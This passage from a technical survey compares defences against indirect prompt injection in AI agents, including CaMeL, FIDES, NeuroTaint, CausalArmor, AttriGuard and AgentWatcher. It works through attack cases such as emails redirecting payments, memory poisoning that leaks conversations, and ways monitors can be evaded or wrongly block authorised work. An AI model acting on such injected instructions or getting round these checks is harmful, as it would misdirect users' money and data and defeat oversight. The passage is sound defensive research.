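Indirect prompt injection is possible because agents read material that strangers can write. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the week's email, one of the emails contains an instruction, and the agent has the tools to carry it out. Defences based on source labels restrict what the agent can do with that email because it came from outside, without trying to recognise the instruction. The mail software already records whether an email came from outside.

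Several of these defences build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools and can only return values such as a date or a summary. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context, which makes information-flow control more flexible.

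### Fixing the plan before reading anything

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, in which the privileged model writes its plan as a program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds temporal logic checks to the design, describes how CaMeL works. A user might, for example, ask the agent to pay Alice 40 dollars, using the account number in her latest email.

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the email, extracts the number and sends the money.
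2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the email tool.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the number. The interpreter stores it with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the payment, a policy receives the name of the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's mailbox, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one. But an attacker could put a false account number in the email, and the number would reach a payment step already in the program. To prevent this, a policy can use the tags to refuse any payment whose account number came from an email.

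CaMeL therefore prevents untrusted text from rewriting the plan, and it runs a step only if the policy accepts the tags on the step's arguments. Neither protection comes with a proof. Garby and colleagues, who found the two leaks described in the previous section, also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer string makes the value count as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose exceptions and changeable types make it hard to determine in advance where information can flow.

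Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary office tasks with injection attacks. The banking part has 16 tasks and nine attacks, which make 144 pairs. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call, so holding the agent to a fixed plan is normally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan may already contain a step that the attacker can use. With CaMeL's policies off, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, compared with none of 588 with the policies on.

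However, the policies reduced the number of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 32 to 18 out of 48 attempts with GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5.

### Checking labels before every tool call

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans one step at a time, as ordinary agents do. Every message and value has a trust label and a list of people who may read it. When FIDES combines two values, only people on both lists may read the result.

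In the earlier example, the user wants to know when Alice's café opens and also wants to pay her. If the agent reads the café's page directly, the conversation becomes untrusted and the payment fails the check. FIDES compares the page's label with the conversation's. Because the page is less trusted, FIDES stores its text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model extract the opening hours into a second variable. As long as the planner doesn't open a variable, the conversation stays trusted and the agent can still pay Alice.

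FIDES applies two main rules to tool calls:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, must have a trusted label.
- A call that sends information may send it only to people on its list of readers.

A developer can apply the first rule only to the decision to make a call, or to the call's arguments as well. In their AgentDojo tests, the researchers checked only the decision for bank transfers. Under that policy, a transfer to Alice goes through even if her account number came from a web page, so an attacker who changes the number on the page receives the money. Checking the arguments too would stop this, but it would also block an honest request to pay the account listed on her page.

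The formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the stored data, and let g be the combined effect of the calls that the agent made. Then

if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, so do g(d₁) and g(d₂)

Explicit secrecy means that the calls cannot copy a secret into a public place. It is weaker than noninterference because it takes the sequence of calls as given. Suppose an agent posts a public message only when the user's balance is above 1,000 dollars. Even if the message doesn't mention the balance, anyone who sees it learns something about the balance, and explicit secrecy allows this. The researchers accept this weakness because full noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. The guarantee also doesn't cover what an observer could learn from timing, and it assumes that the model always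 gives the same output for the same input.

In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. These counts come from a manual review, done because AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against the full system. The researchers marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks use, so the tests measure how well the checks work when the labels are right, not how often a real company would label its data correctly.

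### Which tasks can an agent still do?

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* classifies tasks by whether their steps depend on what the data contains. A task is data-independent if a single sequence of actions solves it whatever the stored data contains. "Send my three latest emails to Bob" is data-independent because the agent can pass the emails along as variables. "Summarise my three latest emails and send Bob the summary" also has fixed steps, but it needs a quarantined model to write the summary. "If one of my three latest emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar" is data-dependent, because the agent can't know whether to call the calendar tool without learning something from the emails.

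The table shows the share of tasks in each AgentDojo environment that are data-dependent, and the percentage of all tasks that agents using OpenAI's o1 model completed without attacks. In the "simple labels" column, one label covers the whole conversation.

| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | No checks | Simple labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
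| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

FIDES loses the most task completions where many tasks are data-dependent. In banking and Slack, it completed about as many tasks as there are data-independent ones, which is roughly the most its rules should allow. In travel, it did worse than simple labels. The policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted conversation as long as no secret leaks, so hiding text in variables helped little there and made planning harder.

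FIDES offers a partial solution for data-dependent tasks, although the tests did not use it. The planner can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, and a policy can allow that answer because the untrusted text then contributes only one bit. A choice among n options contributes at most log₂ n bits. But the number of bits is a poor measure of possible harm. If the user says "pay the invoice if the email says it is overdue", a false yes is enough to trigger the payment.

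Passing the checks doesn't mean that the agent decided well. In one banking task, the agent has to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. It could see the transactions' amounts and dates but not their descriptions, which were hidden because they were untrusted. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule, because the agent had not read anything untrusted, but it made the decision without the text most likely to explain the payment.

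### "Do what this email asks"

Labels are least useful when the user lets untrusted text determine what the agent does. Several AgentDojo banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design. In the rerun of CaMeL without policies, one task was to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool. The program was fixed before the file was read, but the file's text could still determine which tools ran, and two attacks succeeded this way.

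Garby and colleagues tried allowing exceptions. Their agent, Randori, runs in LLMBDA, the agent programming language whose security theorem the previous section described. The planner may "endorse" a value, relabelling it from untrusted to trusted, but it must write the endorsement into the plan before seeing any outside data. Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successes came from the same attack on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to follow payment instructions in a file and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but the agent also fails the task when nobody has tampered with the file.

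The legitimate file and its replacement arrive by the same route and with the same user permission, so no label distinguishes them. Someone has to read the file and judge whether the user would want this payment. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks they meant to stop.

Other systems lose a similar share of tasks. TypeGuard, built by Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers say that many of these tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggest asking the user to confirm, which leaves the user to judge the content.

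An attack may also succeed without a forbidden tool call. If the user asks for a summary of recent emails, one of those emails can lead the quarantined model to return an empty or slanted summary, which the agent then delivers as planned. One AgentDojo attack aims only to make the assistant recommend a particular place to visit. FIDES does not stop such attacks and excludes them from its count of successful ones. It notes that the text still has an untrusted label, which an interface could show to the user. *SPA* also treats displaying text as an action with its own policy. But an accurate summary of the same emails would have the same label, so a policy that uses the label to block the slanted summary would also block the accurate one. Telling them apart requires comparing the summary with the emails.

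### When labels spread too far

Hiding text in variables delays label creep, but once the planner opens one untrusted variable, the rest of the conversation is untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end state "label explosion", in which every piece of data is labelled as coming from everywhere, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

An agent's attempts to fix its own mistakes can also spread untrusted labels. Suppose a planner's program reads a web page and then crashes. The error message may contain text from the page, so a second program written in response to it is also untrusted and can't make a payment. CaMeL starts each new attempt with clean labels and censors the error messages, but Garby and colleagues criticise this approach because it offers no formal guarantee. Randori instead lets the planner test its program on an artificial copy of the world, where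 every reply is safe to trust. Once the program works there, Randori runs it on the real data.

Agents that keep memories have the same problem over longer periods. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which an untrusted document or website planted an instruction in the app's saved memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. A label could have prevented this only if it had stayed attached to the memory after the first conversation ended. *SPA*, which is designed for agents with memory, checks the labels in a plan before the plan runs. This blocks attacks through memory but leads to the label creep between sessions described earlier.

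Designers therefore need a safe way to remove labels, as Gregory and colleagues concluded from their simulations. Endorsement is one option, and in LLMBDA it comes with a theorem. Relabelling data as trusted cannot reveal secrets, whatever the attacker puts in the untrusted inputs. The only exception concerns programs that may never finish. If two runs differ only in their secrets, and fail to finish with probabilities q₁ and q₂, then

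difference between their visible results ≤ (q₁ + q₂) / 2

where the difference is half the sum, over all visible outcomes, of the gap between the two runs' probabilities. If both programs always finish, the secrets have no visible effect at all.

The theorem does not determine which data deserves trust. Randori leaves that to the planner, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops the planner from endorsing too much. Still, allowing endorsements is useful. Randori completed 36 of 48 attempts with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. With Qwen3.7-plus, forbidding endorsement reduced the number of completed attempts from 36 to 30.

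*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signatures could also justify some exceptions, such as giving signed documentation a less restrictive label, although a signature shows only who published a text.

Another option, described earlier, is to measure which inputs influenced the output and drop the labels of the rest. When Xu and colleagues tried this in one agent, their tool missed a real flow in 3.9% of runs. The next section covers whether measured influence is a sign of attack.

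### Tracing a flow after the words have changed

CaMeL and FIDES attach labels as data arrives and carry them forward. An investigator who has only the log of a finished run has to work backwards, and the text may have changed along the way. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present a tool for this called NeuroTaint. It looks for flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions, and they distinguish three kinds:

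- **Paraphrase.** A research agent reads a web page that tells it to include a confidential patient note in a report, in different words. The report reveals the note's content but shares no exact phrase with the source.
- **Influence on a choice.** A search result leads the agent to send its findings to an outside server when it would normally have run some code. The text of the search result appears nowhere in the call.
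- **Memory.** An agent stores a confidential financial forecast in one session and puts it in a report several days later. The log of the second session doesn't show where the forecast came from.

When the agent stores a note in memory, NeuroTaint saves the source label with it and restores the label when the agent retrieves the note, as in ordinary label tracking. To detect paraphrase, it runs tests from the most exact to the loosest. It first looks for a unique marker it added to the source, then for shared sequences of characters. If both fail, it converts the source and the action's arguments into vectors that represent their meaning, and reports a flow if their cosine similarity is at least 0.60. It also compares the action with small pieces of the source, since one planted sentence hardly affects the vector for a long page.

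If none of these tests finds a match, NeuroTaint checks whether the source influenced the agent's choice of action. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder in a copy of the log and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. This resembles the ablations described earlier, except that NeuroTaint has a model predict the outcome instead of measuring it.

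Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios in 20 real agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, an untrusted source is meant to affect a sensitive action. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real flows found), was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 flows across sessions or agents, while FIDES found 5. It also found 37 of 40 influences on a choice, while FIDES found 17.

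The comparison is weaker evidence about FIDES than these numbers suggest. The researchers designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow that their own tool looks for, and two of them checked its answers, although they fixed the answers before comparing the tools. Raising an alarm in all 400 scenarios would score 0.667, higher than FIDES scored. A system that gives every output the combined label of its inputs should come close to that, since it errs by raising too many alarms. But FIDES raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This looks more like a problem with how the test connected FIDES to those frameworks than a weakness of labels. On two older benchmarks, where the task is to judge whether an action was unsafe, the two tools scored almost the same.

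TaintBench also counts a flow as real if the scenario was designed to produce one, even if the agent refused to cooperate. The main results used GPT-4.1 mini, which usually followed the attack's instructions. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547, partly because some of the flows counted as real never happened.

NeuroTaint's false alarms show that it is not a provenance-only check by the definition used here, because it infers where something came from by comparing meanings. In 140 scenarios, the source and the action both occurred but had no connection, and NeuroTaint raised only one false alarm. In another 14, the action happened to concern the same topic as the untrusted source without drawing on it, and NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14. The two groups differed in how similar the texts' content was, so NeuroTaint can mistake two texts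 on the same subject for a source and its copy. An attacker might also avoid detection by getting the agent to reword a text until the similarity falls below 0.60.

*SafeFlow* (2026), a label system for groups of agents, limits the damage that such mistakes can do. It uses a language model to find evidence of a flow when matching words is not enough, but the model's explanation alone cannot release data. If different sources of labels disagree, SafeFlow keeps all the labels. Data therefore keeps its existing labels even if the model misses a connection between two texts, but SafeFlow may block a harmless action if the model wrongly finds one.

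## Does influence from an untrusted source mean an agent is under attack?

Label creep can block a payment because of a web page that had nothing to do with it. A guardrail that measures influence lets the agent read the page and intervenes only when outside text appears to have driven a risky action. This works only if hijacked and legitimate actions have different main causes. For example, a line on a web page is the main cause of a payment to Mallory, while the user's request should be the main cause of a payment to Alice, even though her account number may have come from outside text.

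### When a passage outweighs the user's request

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, describe a guardrail that compares the influence of the user's request with that of each tool result. It runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending money. Using leave-one-out ablation, it removes the request and each tool result in turn and computes

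support(X) = [ log p(action | whole context) − log p(action | context without X) ] / number of tokens in the action

It flags a tool result S if

support(S) > support(request) − τ

At τ = 0, this flags every tool result that supports the action more than the request does. Raising τ flags more of them.

Suppose the order to pay Mallory is 20 tokens long. Removing the web page lowers the order's log-probability by 30, and removing the user's request lowers it by 2. The page's support is 1.5 per token and the request's is 0.1, so CausalArmor flags the page. This test is provenance-only because it measures the page's effect without interpreting its content.

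Once CausalArmor flags a text, a second model does read it and rewrites it, removing instructions and keeping facts that the user's task needs. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the flagged text, and the agent then chooses its action again. In one test, a user asked the agent to follow a landlord's notice about a rent increase. An attacker had added a false message saying that the file was in "preview mode" until the agent made a payment. When the guardrail cleaned only the file, the agent still sent the money, because its earlier reasoning repeated the false requirement. Blanking out such reasoning reduced the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

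Kim and colleagues tested the guardrail on AgentDojo, the benchmark from the previous section. It reduced the success rate of the benchmark's main attack from 32.5% to 0.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, and from 5.1% to 0.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. When there was no attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed slightly more tasks with the guardrail than without it (56.3% against 53.6%), while Gemini 3 Pro completed fewer (86.6% against 92.8%). Two trained detectors that scan tool results for injections lowered Gemini 3 Pro's completion rate much further, to 59% and 65%.

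Kim and colleagues also prove a bound for a run of T steps in which m harmful actions are possible:

chance of a successful attack ≤ T × m × e^−(β + γ)

Here β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the flagged text is gone, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With 10 steps, 5 harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is about 0.2%. However, the proof assumes the cleaning works and does not cover how often the guardrail flags harmless text.

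An attacker could try to avoid a flag by spreading an instruction over several tool results. If two pages contain the same instruction, removing either one may change little, as in the earlier example of two documents that state the same fact. Kim and colleagues expect such attacks to be hard to construct because one passage usually has to trigger the action. They suggest that future versions could score groups of passages together.

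### When outside text can no longer give orders

Deleting the bank's reply removes any instructions in it, but it also removes the account number that the agent needs. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to separate the two. Their guardrail keeps the information in outside text, weakens its power to direct the agent, and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. Ideally, it would measure the "control effect" of outside text on a tool call c:

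control effect(c) = log p(c | original text) − log p(c | text that informs but does not direct)

Commercial models often do not reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a replay instead.

1. When the agent proposes a call, a language model rewrites the earlier tool results. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into descriptions, so an order to email a file becomes a remark that the text asks for this. A stricter setting also weakens the reasons that a text gives for an action.
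2. The agent receives the rewritten results, along with the user's request and its own earlier actions, and proposes its next step again.
3. If the replay contains an identical call, AttriGuard allows the original. If the replay does not use that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the original. If the tool is the same but the details differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

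In the payment example, the rewritten bank reply still contains Alice's account number, so the agent should still pay her in the replay. The line on the web page becomes a report that somebody wants money sent to Mallory, which gives the agent less reason to send it. AttriGuard therefore targets the difference between information and authority. Both the rewriting and the final judgment depend on what the text means, so the method needs more than provenance.

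In He and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, none of four standard attacks succeeded against AttriGuard. Without it, they succeeded on average 17% of the time against Gemini and 15% against Llama. When there was no attack, AttriGuard raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed from 58% to 67%, but lowered Llama's from 60% to 54%. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but with it Gemini completed only 38% of tasks and Llama 37%. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, 12% of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard rewrote only structured data, and none did when it also turned commands into reports.

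Attackers who adapted their text succeeded only occasionally in both teams' tests. Against AttriGuard, they succeeded only when their goals could be mistaken for part of the user's task.

He et al. excluded 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from the AgentDojo tests. In some of these, the attacker only wanted to change the agent's written answer. In others, the user had let outside text, such as a to-do list in a file, determine what the agent should do. Attacks against Randori succeeded on this kind of task.

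Delegation can also be partial. A user may ask the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it is not. The user has then allowed the page to determine which of the two gets the email, but an email to Carol would require further influence from the page, which AttriGuard could detect. He and colleagues acknowledge that the more a user delegates, the less this kind of test can reveal, because it cannot check whether the delegated content is genuine.

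### Moving the account number

CausalArmor assumes that in ordinary work the user's request has more influence on a privileged action than any tool result does. Ahad and colleagues checked this on 29 privileged decisions from 25 tasks that contained no attack. The request had the greater influence in 75% of decisions where the user had supplied the value the action needed, but in only 17% where the agent had to look it up. Harmless tasks can therefore produce the pattern that CausalArmor treats as a sign of attack, though the sample is small and does not show how common such lookups are in real use.

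These tasks also differed in other ways, so the researchers built 24 matched cases in which they could change one thing at a time. In one version, the user asks the agent to pay Alice and gives her account number. In the other, the user leaves the number out and a legitimate banking tool returns it. The user's permission, the number, the payment and its effect are the same in both. There are six cases each for making a payment, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack.

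The researchers scored each action with a version of CausalArmor's measure:

margin = support(request) − support(outside text)

A lower margin looks more like an attack. Moving the value from the user to the tool lowered the margin in all 24 cases, both when Llama 3.3 70B computed the scores and when Gemma 3 12B did. With Llama, the margin fell by an average of 1.18, because support from the request fell by 0.43 and support from the tool rose by 0.75. The moved value accounted for 99.7% of the change with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma.

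The measure correctly showed that the text supplying the digits has a large effect on the probability of the payment. CausalArmor's test is misleading when it treats that effect as evidence that the choice of payee came from the tool.

Ahad and colleagues also tested how the score responds to a real violation by replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one that used the same tool, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. The table compares the two changes.

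| Result | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in margin when the value moves from user to tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases in which this move looks more like an attack | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average difference in margin between unauthorised and authorised action | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which the unauthorised action looks more like an attack | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases in which the harmless move shifts the margin further | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

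Unauthorised actions had lower margins on average with both models, so the score does respond to attacks. But on average the harmless move changed the margin more than the loss of authorisation did, so an overseer who sees a large drop can't tell which of the two happened. The evidence that the move has the larger effect is stronger with Llama than with Gemma, where this was true in only 14 of 24 cases.

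### Choosing a threshold

Ahad and colleagues tried every possible threshold a guardrail could use on their scores, and none fully separated authorised from unauthorised actions. A threshold low enough to avoid all false alarms caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. CausalArmor's default of τ = 0 caught 36 with Llama and 44 with Gemma, but also flagged 30 and 35 of the 48 authorised actions.

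If Llama's rates held in the earlier example, where 10 of 1,000 payments were hijacked, the default threshold would flag seven or eight of the hijacked payments and about 619 of the 990 legitimate ones. The stricter threshold would flag two or three hijacked payments and no legitimate ones. A guardrail that cancels payments could only use the stricter threshold, so it would miss most of the hijacked payments.

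CausalArmor can tolerate more false alarms because it responds to a flag by cleaning the text instead of cancelling the action. If the cleaning model keeps the account number, the user's payment to Alice still goes through after a short delay. In a separate check of 26 harmless decisions, the researchers' version intervened in 18 and cleaned 53 of 96 tool results, which took about 2.4 seconds per intervention. The researchers did not show that these interventions made any task fail. CausalArmor could therefore do well on AgentDojo despite many false alarms, so its good results there are little evidence of how well the score detects authorisation.

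The matched experiment used constructed cases, so its percentages are not estimates of what would happen in deployment. The researchers supplied the unauthorised actions themselves and measured how the models scored them, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would choose such actions. They also rebuilt CausalArmor's score from the published description because the code was not available. In a broader test, their version completed 51.5% of harmless tasks and let 3.4% of attacks succeed. These results are in the same general range as the original's with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rebuilt version is less secure. The central finding depends less on these details, because any score that credits a source for supplying the account number will change when the number comes from somewhere else.

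### Adding a monitor that reads the text

A natural response is to use influence only to find the relevant text and then have a model read it, as *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does. The system uses attention weights, which the next section covers, to select up to three influential passages. A small language model, the monitor, receives these passages with the user's task and the proposed action, and follows written rules to judge whether the passages contain an injection. One rule treats an instruction as harmless if the user's task requires it, and another allows content from a source that the user named.

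Reading an agent's output can reveal attacks that data-flow rules miss. For example, an attacker may leave an email's recipient unchanged but get the agent to add a phishing advertisement to the message. A policy that checks only the recipient would allow the email.

In the developers' own AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o mini, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 22% to 1% or less. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. Most of the protection seems to come from having a monitor read the text, because the monitor stopped AgentDojo attacks about as well when Wang and colleagues gave it all the text instead of selected passages. Selecting passages made more difference in some tests with long documents. In a code-completion test, it reduced the success of one attack from 10% to 3%.

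Ahad and colleagues gave AgentWatcher the authorised and unauthorised actions from their matched cases. The outside text agreed with the user in one condition and contained a conflicting instruction in the other.

| Outside text | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 4 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Conflicts with the user | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

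The monitor distinguished the two kinds of action fairly well when the text agreed with the user, but flagged everything when the text conflicted with the user. This may be partly because its instructions require it to report any injection it finds, even if the agent's response is correct. It therefore checks whether the text contains an injection, not whether the user authorised the action. If a web page contains an instruction to pay Mallory, but the agent ignores it and makes an authorised payment to Alice, the page still contains an injection.

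Flagging the page is reasonable, since the agent may obey it later. Cancelling the payment to Alice is harder to justify. If software cancels every flagged action, anyone who can add a line to a web page may be able to stop a legitimate payment without persuading the agent of anything. Ahad and colleagues did not test this attack end to end.

Ahad and colleagues ran AgentWatcher on 200 AgentDojo inputs that contained injections. Turning it on reduced attack success from 16% to 0%, but also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 60% to 28%. Wang and colleagues reported a loss of only two percentage points, partly because they measured task completion when no attack was present. In addition, the software in Ahad and colleagues' test responded to a flag by cancelling the pending call and deleting earlier tool results, so an agent that had already looked up Alice's number could lose it.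 Their figures therefore reflect the whole system's response to a flag as well as the monitor's judgment.

Some harmless instructions are also hard to recognise as harmless. In one test, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and an email in the inbox from Alice asked for a light bulb and gave her account login to pay for it. The monitor flagged the email as an injection. The email was an ordinary part of the test data, but the user's task didn't include buying a light bulb.

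Other detectors that read text make much cruder mistakes. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran a range of them on harmless tool outputs and found false-alarm rates from 0% to over 90%. Two of the detectors, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard, would have stopped 69% and 60% of AgentDojo tasks. The outputs they flagged contained no instructions, and a typical one confirmed a password change. ProtectAI v2 had flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so testing it on web pages would not have revealed the problem. Two other detectors would have stopped 0% and 3% of the tasks, so this many false alarms are avoidable.

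*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that filtering malicious text without limiting authority treats only a symptom, and that limiting authority without tracking untrusted influence addresses only part of the cause. AgentWatcher's results fit the first point. The monitor can classify the text correctly without establishing whether the software should make the payment.

### What happens after a block

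AttriGuard showed no sign of avoiding this problem, even though it makes a decision about the action itself. Ahad and colleagues ran it 240 times on authorised actions and 240 times on unauthorised ones from the matched cases. It blocked 113 of the authorised actions and 87 of the unauthorised ones, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true blocking rate could be higher for either kind.

| Stage | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
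|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically because the replay proposed an identical call | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the judging model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judging model | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 | 87 |

The judging model blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed, compared with 66% of the authorised ones. But it reviewed fewer unauthorised actions, because the replay reproduced unauthorised calls more often. The study does not establish why. The rewritten text may still have steered the agent, in which case the replay would repeat the original mistake and AttriGuard would count the match as evidence that the call was legitimate.

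AttriGuard did much better in live runs, where the agent chose its own actions and could continue after a block. Ahad and colleagues ran 14 ordinary benchmark tasks five times each per condition, for 420 runs. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The outcome the user had authorised occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, but that difference could be due to chance.

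The researchers predicted that AttriGuard would block more of the outcomes users had authorised when the outside text conflicted with the request than when it agreed, but they found the opposite. AttriGuard reduced authorised outcomes from 60 of 70 to 52 when the text agreed, and from 41 to 35 when no text was added. This is good evidence that AttriGuard can prevent harm in practice, but it comes from 14 tasks and one fixed conflicting instruction that nobody had tailored to the defence.

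AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals in the runs with conflicting text, and in 12 of them the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked 9 authorised proposals, and the agent didn't recover from any of those blocks, so a wrong block usually kept the user from getting the outcome they had asked for.

The same runs revealed a flaw in the tested version of AttriGuard. After certain blocks, it skipped its check on the agent's next group of tool calls. Of 168 privileged calls made with the defence on, 18 ran unchecked, and two of those produced the unauthorised outcome. A small change to the code restored the check, and the researchers do not claim that other versions have the flaw.

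Ordinary measures of task success can miss some of these effects. In 13 of the 420 runs, the benchmark counted the task as complete even though the agent had not produced the outcome the user authorised. In five others, it counted the task as a failure even though the agent had produced that outcome. A guardrail's reported utility therefore does not show exactly how often users get the payment, email or calendar entry they asked for.

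He et al. suggest that in long tasks, AttriGuard could ask the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. For the payment, this would work well against an attack that changes Alice to Mallory, since the user knows whom they meant to pay. It would work less well against an attack that keeps Alice's name but changes her account number, because the user asked the agent to look the number up and may not know it.

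## What do attention patterns show, and what do internal representations add?

The guardrails in the previous section rerun a model with parts of its input removed or reworded, so each check takes extra computation. The attention weights from the original run already provide some evidence about sources, and Sightline uses them to estimate which inputs a model used. Anyone with access to the model's internals can add up the weights that fell on the user's request, the bank's reply and the café's web page. The model also computes vectors (long lists of numbers) that represent what it took from each position.

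### How one attention head works

A language model consists of layers. Each layer takes one vector per token, updates it and passes it on. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023 that several of the studies below used, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024.

When a head updates the vector at position i, it adds

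output(i) = Σ α(i, j) × f(xⱼ), where f(x) = x × V × O

The sum runs over the positions j that the head can draw on, and xⱼ is the vector at position j. The value matrix V and the output matrix O turn that vector into the one the head passes on. To get the attention weight α(i, j), the head compares a "query" computed at position i with a "key" computed at position j, then scales the weights to add up to 1.

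The formula separates the source of the information from its content. The weight α(i, j) is how much the head takes from position j, and f(xⱼ) is what it takes. When the agent is about to write Alice's account number, a head might put 0.8 of its weight on the digits in the bank's reply. It could put the same weight there whether the digits are 4417 or 7714, because they differ in f(xⱼ).

An attention weight is an imperfect record of the source, partly because a large weight contributes little when the vector it multiplies is short. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2 to the sum, while a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1 contributes only 1.

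*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in BERT, an older language model. BERT's attention heads put large weights on the token that separates two passages, but earlier researchers had found that changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the transformed vectors that the weights multiply and found that the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is useful to it, and the separator seems to be a harmless place to put them. Commas and full stops showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Ranking an agent's sources by raw attention could therefore overrate a page with a lot of punctuation.

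Attention weights also refer to positions rather than to the original words. In the first layer, the vector at a position encodes little more than its own token, but later layers add information from other positions. Suppose a head in layer 10 copies "Mallory" from the web page to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a head in layer 20 takes the name from there. The weight in layer 20 falls on a marker the application wrote, although the name came from the web page.

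### Learning which heads to use

Researchers have often averaged the weights over all heads to estimate a source's influence, but this works well for some models and badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much each head's weights reveal about the effect of removing text. Their method, AT2, computes

score(s) = Σ θ(h) × A(h, s)

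where A(h, s) is the weight that head h gives to source s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ(h) is a learned coefficient for that head.

To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 example prompts, deleted random parts of each one 32 times, and recorded how the probability of the original response changed. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these changes. This one-time process takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run, whereas ContextCite, the ablation method described earlier, needs at least 32 runs for similar accuracy.

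One of their examples pairs a report of an American football game with a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. The answer mentioned distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One attention head put high weights on those three numbers in the report, while two others attended to text that seemed unrelated.

AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's approach with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where simply averaging attention weights did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of prompts worked about as well as those learned for the specific task. AT2 can therefore discount a head whose attention weights are usually uninformative, but it cannot correct a single misleading weight in an otherwise useful head.

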